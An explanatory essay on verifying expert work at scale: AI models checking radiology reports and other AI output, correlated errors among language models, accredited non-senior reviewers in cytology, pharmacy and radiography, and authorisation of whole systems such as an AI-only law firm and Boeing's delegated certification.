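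Rules that raise too many false alarms also lose their effect, because people stop reading the warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Language models may help by taking context into account. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an older commercial tool that looked for reports confusing left and right. Only 36% of the 898 reports it flagged contained that error. A newer tool based on generative AI reached 97.4% accuracy from the text alone and 98.3% when it also examined the images.

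### AI that proofreads reports

A language model can also check a whole draft for mistakes that nobody has written a rule for. Much of the evidence comes from radiology. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, collected reports with real errors that radiologists at one hospital had made. In a set of 200 reports, half of them free of errors, the model DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors. Junior radiologists found 80% and senior radiologists 78%, differences that could easily be due to chance. The model wrongly flagged 3% of the error-free reports, and the senior radiologists flagged none of them.

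The model and the radiologists tended to miss different kinds of errors. DeepSeek-R1 found 93% of errors of meaning, compared with 74% for senior radiologists. But it found only 53% of statements that should not have been in the report, compared with 84% for junior radiologists. There were few errors in each category, but the results suggest that a radiologist working with the model could catch more than either alone.

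Results also depend on how an organisation sets up the checker. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, the same model found 61% of errors when given only instructions and 84% when also given a few worked examples. Two residents (doctors in training) found 52% and 53%.

Zhou and colleagues excluded misdiagnoses and any error that could be confirmed only by rechecking the images. The remaining errors were visible in the text, such as a report that describes a cyst in the left kidney and later places it in the right. A fluent report can overlook a tumour without containing any such contradiction. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a checker that compares the text with scores from image-recognition software, which could in principle reveal an omission. However, the study's "correct" answers depended partly on those same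 scores, so it tested how well the checker compared a report with the software's findings, not whether those findings were right. Later research will need to test whether the flags help clinicians.

Test sets full of errors also make AI checkers look more useful than they would be in practice. If 1% of reports contain an error and the checker wrongly flags 10% of the error-free ones, it raises about ten false alarms for every real error. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a checker on 1,000 reports that a hospital database listed as error-free. Its simplest version flagged about 190, of which 12 contained real errors.

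The researchers then split the work into steps. A cheap model removed headers and other irrelevant text, and a stronger one listed possible errors, then reconsidered each one in a separate pass. This version flagged only 88 reports and found 14 real errors. If a radiologist needs a minute to judge each flag, the expert time per error found falls from about 16 minutes to about six. A full check of every draft in the illustrative case takes more than six hours per error, so even a checker whose flags are mostly wrong can save a lot of time. But nobody reread the reports that the AI passed, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

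There is some similar evidence from law. In 2024, researchers at Onit, a company that sells legal software, compared language models with junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers on a small set of procurement contracts, using senior lawyers' answers as the standard. The best models identified legal problems about as accurately as the junior lawyers and much faster. As with the radiology reports, the documents contained everything the reviewers needed.

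### What happens after the AI raises a flag

Finding an error helps only if somebody corrects it. The largest trial of this took place in Kenya, at primary care clinics run by the company Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, see most of the patients there, and an AI system checks their notes. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the AI writes the draft and a human reviews it.

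According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the first version of the system gave feedback only when a clinician asked, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The company redesigned it to run in the background and check the record at key moments, such as when the clinician enters a diagnosis. The study reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with this version.

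Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and about 9,700 patients. Experts who reviewed a sample of the records judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better when officers had the AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, although failures were so rare that it could have missed a modest one.

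The officers' response to warnings may explain part of this. Experts examined 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts and considered 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of those cases and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The formula for residual errors holds only if someone corrects every error a check finds, and in these clinics that often didn't happen. The tool didn't save time either, since the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

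### When two models make the same mistake

In Kenya the AI checked a person's work. When an AI checks another AI's work, both may make the same mistakes. Suppose 2% of drafts contain errors and the checker misses 10% of those drafts, as it might if its mistakes were independent of the writer's. If someone corrects everything it finds, 0.2% of drafts still contain errors, or 20 out of 10,000. If the checker instead misses 60% because it tends to be wrong about the same things as the writer, 1.2% still contain errors, or 120 out of 10,000. An organisation that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of six.

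Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If two models judge the same statements, with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the share that both get wrong is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂)).

The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With error rates of 2% and 10%, the sum is 0.2% + ρ × 4.2%. A correlation of 0.24 raises the shared errors from 0.2% to 1.2%.

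Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the answers of open models. Their models erred much more than 2% of the time, so the figure may not apply to a very accurate system. But they studied models judging fixed statements, and note that errors may overlap more when one model judges text that another has written.

Buying the checker from a different company is an obvious precaution, but it is an improvement only if that checker is also accurate enough. In one test, this lowered the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another test, that share rose slightly. The checker's own error rate helps explain why. Two models that each err on 10% of statements, with a correlation of 0.36, both err on 4.2% of statements. If the second model comes from another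 company and the correlation is 0.26, but it errs on 15% of statements, both err on 4.3%.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

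These percentages measure how similar two models' wrong answers are, not how often a checker misses the writer's errors. They matter because organisations usually release a draft when the two models agree, and a person looks at the case only when they differ. If both models give the same wrong answer, nobody reviews it.

Adding more models doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. To find how many independent votes such a panel is worth, Kohli used the formula

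k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases. The questions often divide human readers too, so a well-defined factual check might produce less overlap.

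In the Colombian study, a majority vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best model alone, answering 84.3% of the legal questions correctly compared with 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote couldn't identify which one. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, which is more than double the share that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. An organisation that measures only how often two models err together may therefore underestimate how often all the models in a panel will.

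Finding some of the errors that AI models share doesn't require an expert. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models about a statement and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error, regardless of which statement is true. A hospital could do the same with "this dose is within the limit" and "this dose exceeds the limit". The test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

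### False confidence or a second pair of eyes

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to verify AI is a trap. In their model, a deployer uses whichever check is cheaper, and AI checks get cheaper as computing power grows, so more and more work counts as verified. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the work, the official figures can hold steady while the work gets worse. The paper is theoretical and presents no data, but the measurements of shared errors support its main assumption.

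Organisations could be misled in the same way. A checker that misses 60% of errors would give an error rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 2%. Kim, Garg and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

Experiments suggest that AI critics can help people find more flaws. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who evaluated summaries with the help of criticisms written by a language model found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. In 2024, another OpenAI team, led by Nat McAleese, trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that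 didn't exist.

The two positions concern different uses of the same tool. In the experiments, a person read the criticism and decided what to do. Catalini and colleagues worry about AI checks that replace the person. The illustrative case shows how much this difference matters. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 7.5% of sound drafts, about the rate in the best version tested by Kim, Lee and colleagues. Suppose also that verifiers spend six minutes on each flagged draft and find 80% of the errors in those drafts.

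| | Checker misses 10% of errors | Checker misses 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours spent on flagged drafts | 92 | 82 |
| Errors left if verifiers stop there | 56 | 136 |
| Errors left if they spend the rest of their 400 hours on randomly chosen unflagged drafts | 51 | 103 |

Even the checker with serious blind spots is useful. With its help, verifiers leave 136 errors after 82 hours, the same number as after 400 hours of random checks. If they work the full 400 hours, they leave 103. The danger is that the organisation believes it has the better checker, dismisses most of its verifiers, and assumes that 56 errors remain when there are 136.

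The random checks of unflagged drafts also show whether the AI checker misses 10% of errors or 60%. Verifiers would find about five errors in those drafts at the lower rate and about 33 at the higher. But they must not assume a draft is safe because the AI has passed it, or this automation bias will hide the difference.

### Work that a proof can settle

Shared blind spots matter much less when the checker is a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical arguments written in a formal language. A small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Sounding persuasive doesn't make a mistake more likely to pass. Catalini and colleagues count mathematical proofs among the work that is much easier to check than to understand fully.

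People can use the same method to prove facts about software. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, and most of it comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation is faithful. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other compilers with millions of random programs and found errors in every one. The errors in CompCert were outside what the proof covered. In one case, the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number.

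Even with a proof, an expert has to check the specification, which states exactly what the proof must establish. Suppose a hospital wants proof that a dispensing machine will never give an overdose, and an engineer specifies that no single dose may exceed the limit. The proof can be correct and the machine can still give an overdose by dispensing four permitted doses within an hour.

Most regulated work has no exact specification. A health plan could write the rule about six weeks of physiotherapy in a formal language, and software could then prove that the refusal in the MRI example follows from the rule and the recorded facts. The refusal would still be wrong, because the record was incomplete. Doctors would have to decide in advance how to handle every exception, including the patient with a new weakness in one leg, to specify "medically necessary" in full. Auditors would face the same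 difficulty in specifying "a fair picture" of a company's accounts.

Formal rules are more promising for some parts of the work, such as dose limits, tax calculations and fixed loan conditions. If an expert spent 40 hours checking that a rule matched the law, and the rule was then applied to 10,000 drafts, the check would take about 14 seconds of expert time per draft. The expert would have to be very careful, because a mistake in the rule would affect every draft that relied on it.

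## Giving checks to accredited reviewers below the senior grade

An organisation that is short of senior experts can train other people to do part of the checking. Health services have done this for decades with staff who are not doctors or pharmacists but are qualified to carry out one defined check. This allows more checking without waiting years for more fully licensed experts. Whether more errors get through depends on how many the new reviewers find, which several professions have tried to measure.

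### How American laboratories screen cervical smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells that a laboratory examines for cancer and the changes that precede it. In the United States, a cytotechnologist, a specialist in examining cells who is not a doctor, usually looks at the slide first. Under the federal rules in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' manual for laboratory inspectors, the laboratory can report the result without involving a pathologist if the cytotechnologist finds nothing abnormal. A pathologist must confirm and sign every result that shows an abnormality, or even just inflamed or healing cells.

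Most smears are normal, so this saves pathologists a lot of time. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers 512,177 cases at a Dallas laboratory, where pathologists carried out about 13 reviews for every 100 cases.

A cytotechnologist may overlook an abnormality, leading the laboratory to report the smear as normal. Laboratories must therefore rescreen at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists call negative before reporting them. They must choose these cases at random but include patients at higher risk, and the screeners should not know in advance which cases will be chosen. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine that patient's normal smears from the previous five years.

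Because the rescreened cases are a small sample, they are more useful for measuring errors than for removing them. Suppose a cytotechnologist reports 8,000 negatives in six months and 1% of them are wrong. A second reader who catches 80% of these errors would find about six among the 800 rescreened cases. If 2% were wrong, the second reader would find about 13, enough to prompt a closer look at the cytotechnologist's work.

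Everyone who examines cervical smears also takes a yearly two-hour test of ten slides. People who keep failing have to stop, and according to CMS they can resume only after 35 hours of formal education and a score of at least 90% on a 20-slide test. In 2025, 97% of the 3,939 cytotechnologists passed the yearly test, as did 84% of the 183 pathologists who screen without a cytotechnologist (CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* has results back to 2015). Those pathologists are few and may not be typical, but their results suggest that a medical degree doesn't replace regular practice at a narrow task.

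A ten-slide test is weak, because someone who judges 80% of slides correctly would pass 38% of the time if passing simply required at least nine right answers. *Pap proficiency testing*, an article in the pathologists' magazine CAP Today, found no solid evidence that the test improves patient care, although the test seems to have discouraged some of the weakest performers from screening.

### A legal limit on the day's work

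The cytology rules also limit how fast people may work, which California's insurance statute and the EU's AI Act do not. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and examining 100 must take at least eight hours of work, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine up to 50. The limit applies to a person's combined work at all laboratories, and each laboratory must record everyone's slides and hours. An inspector can therefore check compliance from the records, which is much harder with a duty to "consider" a patient's history.

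The 100 slides are a maximum, and CMS forbids laboratories to use the number as a target. A supervisor must set each screener's individual limit based on their accuracy and reassess it at least every six months.

The number has little science behind it. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on women harmed by missed abnormalities, at a time when people in some laboratories were examining about 200 slides a day or more, and Congress passed a law the next year. Birdsong (2012), in a presentation to a federal advisory committee, recalled that regulators had no robust data for setting a limit but clearly needed one. New York set its own limit for cervical slides at 80 a day, or up to 96 for screeners with individual approval. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the limit to 100. Even a rough limit rules out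 the worst cases, such as the insurance refusals that doctors reportedly signed in 1.2 seconds.

Computers complicated the count. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a system that scans a slide and picks out 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the cytotechnologist to examine. If they all look normal, the result is negative. If any looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist examines the whole slide. Laboratories counted this work in different ways, so the FDA published a common method, FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*:

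- a slide on which someone examines only the selected fields counts as half a slide;
- a slide that someone examines in full by hand counts as one;
- a slide that gets both kinds of examination counts as one and a half.

The total still cannot exceed 100. If a cytotechnologist looks at the selected fields on 100 slides and then examines 30 of them in full, the count is 70 × 0.5 + 30 × 1.5 = 80. Someone who never needs to examine a whole slide can get through 200 a day, at 2.4 minutes each. That pace caused alarm in 1987, although people then had to search the entire slide. Elsheikh (2012), presenting for a professional taskforce, considered higher productivity the most striking result of these systems, rather than better detection.

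The same count now applies to cases read with AI. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) gives instructions for a system that shows the reader a gallery of the most suspicious cells. Each case counts as half a slide, so the limit is again 200 a day. According to the FDA, readers in the company's trial at four laboratories called 8.3% of abnormal cases normal with the AI and 9.9% without it. That difference could be due to chance. False alarms rose slightly with the AI, and readers at one laboratory found significantly fewer abnormal cases with it (88%, compared with 93% without it).

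The trial provides only weak support for a pace of 200 a day. Among its 12 cytotechnologists, the median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the share of abnormal cases found ranged from 81% to 98%. Hologic found almost no relationship between speed and accuracy, but comparing different people does not show whether one person becomes less accurate when working faster. More than a third of the trial's cases were abnormal, compared with about one in 20 at the Dallas laboratory before it adopted the system, so the trial did not test whether reviewers miss more abnormal cases when such cases are rare. The person who found the highest share of abnormal cases was the slowest, at 148 seconds. Two hundred cases in eight hours would allow 144 seconds each, which is a good reason to set a separate limit for each person.

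After the Dallas laboratory introduced the AI, cases per cytotechnologist rose from 74.5 to 94.7 a day. Pathologists' reviews also rose, from 106 to 145 a day, probably in large part because readers called more smears abnormal. Making junior reviewers faster can therefore give senior experts more work. Weatherhead and colleagues, one of whom works for Hologic, could not tell how many abnormalities the laboratory missed before or after the change.

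### Pharmacy technicians and radiographers

In some hospitals, one pharmacy technician fills trays with patients' medicines and another checks them. American pharmacists call this "tech-check-tech". California's regulation allows it only after a pharmacist has approved the order. The second technician checks only that the tray contains what the pharmacist approved, not whether a drug suits the patient.

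*Documenting the evolution of the relationship between the pharmacy support workforce and pharmacists to support patient care* cites a review of several studies in which technicians checked about as accurately as pharmacists. A 2011 review by Alex Adams and colleagues put average accuracy at 99.6% for technicians and 99.3% for pharmacists. As with the chest X-ray software, such figures are a poor guide to the detection rate when errors are rare. If 0.5% of doses were wrong, someone who approved every tray without looking would be 99.5% accurate.

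Technicians also do well at related clerical tasks. *Roles and impact of pharmacy technicians on hospital wards* covers a study in which technicians made errors in 3.8% of the discharge prescriptions they transcribed, compared with 18.7% for physicians.

Radiographers take X-rays, and in the UK those with further training can also write the report that a radiologist would otherwise write. Reporting requires more judgement than checking a tray. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, tested radiographer reporting at a London hospital. Three radiographers reported chest X-rays of patients referred by their family doctors, and radiologists also reported 8,258 of the same images without seeing the radiographers' reports.

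The two reports agreed in 83.5% of cases. Specialist chest radiologists then examined the other 1,361 cases without knowing who had written which report. Of these, they judged 61.6% of the radiographers' reports and 61.1% of the radiologists' reports accurate. That means at least 6% of all reports from each group were inaccurate. The true share is probably higher, because no specialist looked for mistakes that both reports shared.

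The radiographers and radiologists flagged the same 48 of the 49 patients who turned out to have lung cancer. When a radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient went home, the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 32 days instead of 63. The trial's protocol, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of chest X-rays from general practice*, allowed radiographers who were unsure to consult a colleague or a consultant radiologist. The trial included only three radiographers at one hospital, so it shows that well-chosen radiographers can match radiologists at this task, but not that every reporting radiographer does.

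*Championing change*, Petts and Neep's study of emergency radiographers in Australia, had a less reassuring result. It compared the radiographers' readings of 838 bone X-rays with the radiologists' reports. The radiographers were right 92% of the time overall but found only 80% of the abnormalities.

### How far supervision stretches

Trained reviewers need a senior expert to consult, and each expert can support only a limited number of them. Some of the best evidence on this comes from anaesthesia. In many American hospitals, an anaesthesiologist oversees several operations at once while a nurse anaesthetist or an assistant stays with each patient. In 2022 Michael Burns and colleagues compared about 579,000 matched patients by how many overlapping operations their anaesthesiologist covered.

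| Average number of overlapping operations | Patients who died or had a major complication |
|---|---|
| One to two | 5.06% |
| More than two, up to three | 5.25% |
| More than three, up to four | 5.75% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is about one extra death or major complication for every 145 patients. The researchers did not assign the workloads at random, so some of the difference may have another cause, such as hospitals stretching their staff on days when other things were also going wrong. The ratios do not carry over directly to paperwork, because a letter, unlike a patient who has stopped breathing, can wait an hour for a senior opinion. But the gradual rise suggests that supervision gets worse well before it visibly fails.

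### A reviewer for AI-drafted letters

Suppose the organisation's 10,000 monthly drafts are letters that an AI system writes to family doctors after hospital appointments. The hospital could train reviewers to compare each letter with the patient's record. The table compares an invented scheme with the cytology rules it draws on.

| Part of the scheme | Cervical smears in the US | AI-drafted clinical letters |
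|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Decide whether a smear is normal | Decide whether the letter matches the record |
| Examination | Ten slides | 100 letters, 50 of them with a seeded error |
| Probation | In New York, an assessment every three months during the first year on a computer-assisted system | A doctor rechecks the first 300 letters |
| Workload cap | 100 slides a day, or a lower personal limit | 60 letters a day |
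| Rescreening | At least 10% of negatives | 10% of approved letters |
| Escalation | All abnormal smears | Any mismatch that could affect care, and any doubt |
| Renewal | Yearly test, with personal limits reassessed every six months | Yearly test, and another after each major AI update |

The reviewer's scope determines which errors they can be expected to find. If the prescription is for 50 milligrams and the AI-drafted letter lists 5, a trained reviewer can see the mistake. A doctor has to judge whether 50 milligrams is safe for a patient with failing kidneys. The reviewer also has to check the record for anything the letter omits, such as a test result that needs follow-up.

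A test with 50 seeded errors measures a candidate's detection rate only roughly. A candidate who finds 40 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate from 67% to 89%.

The probation period tests whether a new reviewer escalates sensibly or keeps flagging sound letters. It can't measure how well the reviewer detects errors, because at a 2% error rate 300 letters contain only about six. Probation takes 30 hours of a doctor's time per reviewer. If each reviewer checks 60 letters a day, the hospital needs about eight reviewers, so the first group would take 240 hours, well over half of one month's senior capacity.

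After that, the scheme starts to save time. Suppose the reviewers flag 660 sound letters and 70% of the 200 with errors. Doctors then spend six minutes each on the 800 flagged letters and 10% of the other 9,200, or 172 hours in total. If they recognise 80% of the errors in the letters they see, about 83 errors remain. If doctors instead checked random drafts for 400 hours, 136 would remain. The scheme leaves fewer errors than this random checking as long as the reviewers flag more than a third of the errors.

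But the reviewers work 1,000 hours a month, so the scheme saves senior time by using far more human time overall. It makes sense where reviewers are much easier to find than doctors.

Giving checks to accredited reviewers also depends on the law. Federal rules allow American laboratories to report a normal smear without a pathologist. If a doctor had to sign every letter, the 228 hours left over would allow about 80 seconds for each, and the signature could easily become nominal review. A regulator would have to let accredited reviewers approve routine letters themselves.

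The same division of work could apply to compliance reports. If a bank's AI drafts a report on possible money laundering, a reviewer can check that the payments it describes took place and that the report includes the customer's other accounts. The bank's compliance officer would still decide whether the pattern is suspicious enough to report to the authorities.

### Credentials that exist now

No widely recognised credential seems to test whether someone can find errors in AI-drafted letters or reports. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance, and ISACA, an association for IT auditors, launched one in auditing AI systems in 2025. Both use multiple-choice exams on subjects such as risk, law and controls. That knowledge is useful to someone deciding how a hospital should use AI, but a candidate can pass without ever correcting a draft.

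Since 2017, the international standard ISO 18587 has listed the skills and qualifications that people who correct machine translations need, but it does not set a minimum share of errors they must find.

Cytotechnologists who use AI have the nearest equivalent. Hologic limits its system to people with approved training and suggests that laboratories consider rechecking some of a new user's cases. The yearly federal test measures whether they can recognise abnormal cells, but not whether they would notice that the AI's gallery had left those cells out.

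### What could go wrong

AI errors may be harder to spot than the errors technicians are used to, because a wrong sentence in a letter can read as well as a correct one, whereas a wrong tablet in a tray looks different from the right one. In Recchia and colleagues' study, non-experts ended up with the right answer on about 38% of the questions that the AI had got wrong, barely above the one-third that the letter scheme needs. They had no special training and no patient record to consult, so accredited reviewers should do better, but the hospital would still have to confirm this with seeded errors before relying on them. Because doctors decide every flagged case, a reviewer who wrongly flags a sound letter adds six minutes of work but doesn't spoil the letter.

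Established professions often resist letting others do their work. The American Medical Association, for example, campaigns against what it calls "scope creep" by other health workers. Its concern for patients may be sincere, but its members also have income to protect. Researchers can have similar interests. A reporting radiographer led the London trial, and anaesthesiologists led the study of overlapping operations. Blind comparisons like the London trial are the best way to settle these disputes, because the specialists who judge the reports cannot favour their own profession.

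Reviewers below the senior grade can also become scarce. The number of people taking the American cytology test fell from 10,740 in 2015 to 8,535 in 2025, and Weatherhead and colleagues describe a shortage of cytotechnologists.

Employers may also use cheaper reviewers to replace senior experts instead of supporting them. At the Dallas laboratory, the average number of pathologists reviewing smears each day fell from 4.4 to 3.4, while their total reviews rose by more than a third. Each pathologist's daily reviews nearly doubled, from about 25 to 47. The new system may have made that pace reasonable. If it didn't, the 100-slide limit would not have protected patients, because pathologists don't have to count slides that somebody else has already examined. A scheme for AI-drafted letters should therefore also limit how many escalated letters a doctor may decide on in a day.

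## Authorising whole systems and firms, and who answers for errors

The hospital's accredited reviewers need 1,000 hours a month to read 10,000 AI-drafted letters, and improving the letters doesn't reduce that time. A regulator can instead approve the system that writes the letters, or the organisation that runs it, and let letters go out without individual sign-off.

An applicant for this kind of approval usually submits a list of the tasks the system may do, test results, and plans for supervising it and handling changes. The applicant also names the people who will answer for the system. The authority studies these documents, inspects the organisation and may test some outputs. After granting approval, it relies on audits, samples and incident reports, and it can suspend or withdraw the approval if they reveal a serious problem.

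Suppose approval takes 1,500 expert hours, a monthly sample of 250 letters takes 25 hours, and each of the developer's four updates a year takes 300 hours to test. The first year takes 3,000 hours, compared with 12,000 for a proper check of every letter. But most letters now go out unchecked, so the system has to make fewer errors. At an error rate of 2%, 200 errors a month would go out. The rate would have to fall to 1.36% to match the 136 errors left by 400 hours of random checks, and to 0.4% to match a proper check of every letter. Finding no errors in a sample of about 940 letters would support the 0.4% figure, allowing for the errors that verifiers miss.

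Frequent updates can use up most of the saving. If the developer changed the system every two weeks, the first year would take 9,600 hours. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer describe planned changes, and the tests it will run, in its original application. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. This works only for changes the manufacturer foresaw.

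### An AI law firm in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm to provide regulated legal services in England and Wales. Garfield recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. A client uploads an invoice and any contract, and the system checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor is solvent. It can then draft a letter demanding payment, issue a claim, answer the defence and prepare the papers for trial. The letter cost £7.50 at launch, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

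The review took eight months. The SRA asked how the firm would check its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system cannot propose case law, and this limit removes the well-known risk of invented precedents. The client must approve every step. Named solicitors remain responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

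A client's approval is a useful check on facts, because the client knows things a lawyer may not, such as whether the debtor has already paid half the bill. But few clients can tell whether the debtor's defence raises a good legal point, and the debtor, who could receive an unjustified claim, has no part in the approval.

Garfield's founder, Philip Young, planned at launch to switch to checking only a sample of documents, but he told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that lawyers still check every document a language model creates before it goes out. Fixed rules control the rest of the process. Lawyers rarely change anything, and Young believes the firm is nearing the point where a human check "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". That could be true if the drafts are very accurate, but the low rate of changes does not prove it. To find out, Garfield would need to plant errors in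 drafts and see whether the lawyers catch them.

Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* reports that Garfield's clients had started more than 600 claims in just over a year, or roughly 50 a month. If each claim needed an hour of a lawyer's time, the four solicitors and one barrister on the team at launch could easily check them all. Garfield therefore offers little evidence yet of how an authorised firm behaves when it has more work than its lawyers can check.

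The firm won its first trial in June 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *First litigation win for AI law firm*, 2026). The client, a freelance consultant, was owed £7,000. Garfield handled the case up to the trial, including four witness statements, and hired a human barrister to argue it. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reports that no lawyer oversaw the pre-trial work, which conflicts with Young's account of the firm's checks. If Young is right, the win came from a supervised system, but one small claim would be weak evidence of accuracy either way.

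In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which applies encoded immigration rules and has people assess questions such as whether someone is credible. Thomas says the SRA authorised it in the same way as any other law firm. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warns that encoded rules may miss a case that falls under an exception. Lund also doubts that complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgment.

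The SRA's announcement about Garfield sets no maximum error rate. The SRA approved an organisation with suitable processes and people who can be punished, as it does with human law firms. A regulator that wanted to drop the lawyers' checks would need something closer to the sampling evidence that Utah requires before each stage of its prescription pilots.

### Aircraft makers that certify their own work

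The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated checks to manufacturers' staff for decades. Since 2005 it has been able to authorise a whole organisation, which then runs a unit to do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays the staff of its unit, who represent the FAA.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examined how the design had won approval.

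Earlier FAA investigations had already found this conflict of interest, with Boeing employees representing the company's interests when they should have represented the FAA's. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in the unit would not advocate for the company. In an internal Boeing survey from late 2016, which a whistleblower gave the committee, 39% of the employees who did this work reported undue pressure. After the crashes, the FAA opened two more investigations into possible pressure on the unit, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

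Some members of the unit did notice problems. Business Jet Traveler cites a case from the House report in which a Boeing representative raised concerns internally in 2016. Boeing did not change the design enough to resolve them, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA, which had the power to refuse approval.

The transport secretary and members of Congress requested a separate review, the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. According to AVweb's summary, *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An authority that delegates detailed work can lose the knowledge it needs to judge that work. In a survey, 54% of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification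 service felt that the agency did not delegate appropriately.

Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate, and Boeing's unit had been issuing these itself. The FAA let Boeing keep its overall authorisation but stopped it from issuing the certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the second time because of production problems. The FAA (2020) promised to review each new MAX in person.

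Independent inspectors still missed a serious fault. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to secure the panel. The FAA was issuing all MAX certificates at the time, but an inspector cannot easily see bolts behind the cabin wall of a finished aircraft.

This helps explain why the FAA later gave the work back to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing certify some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency. The FAA used the time it saved to put more inspectors on the factory floor to watch critical stages of assembly. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) returned the power to certify all aircraft of both types, because eight months of data had shown comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's.

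Alternating weeks is a sensible design because both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories in the same period, so a large difference would have been hard to attribute to changes in production. But the announcement gives no figures, and Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results. Similar findings would also be reassuring only if both groups found most of the faults. The FAA still audits production, and Boeing's wider authorisation comes up for renewal in 2028.

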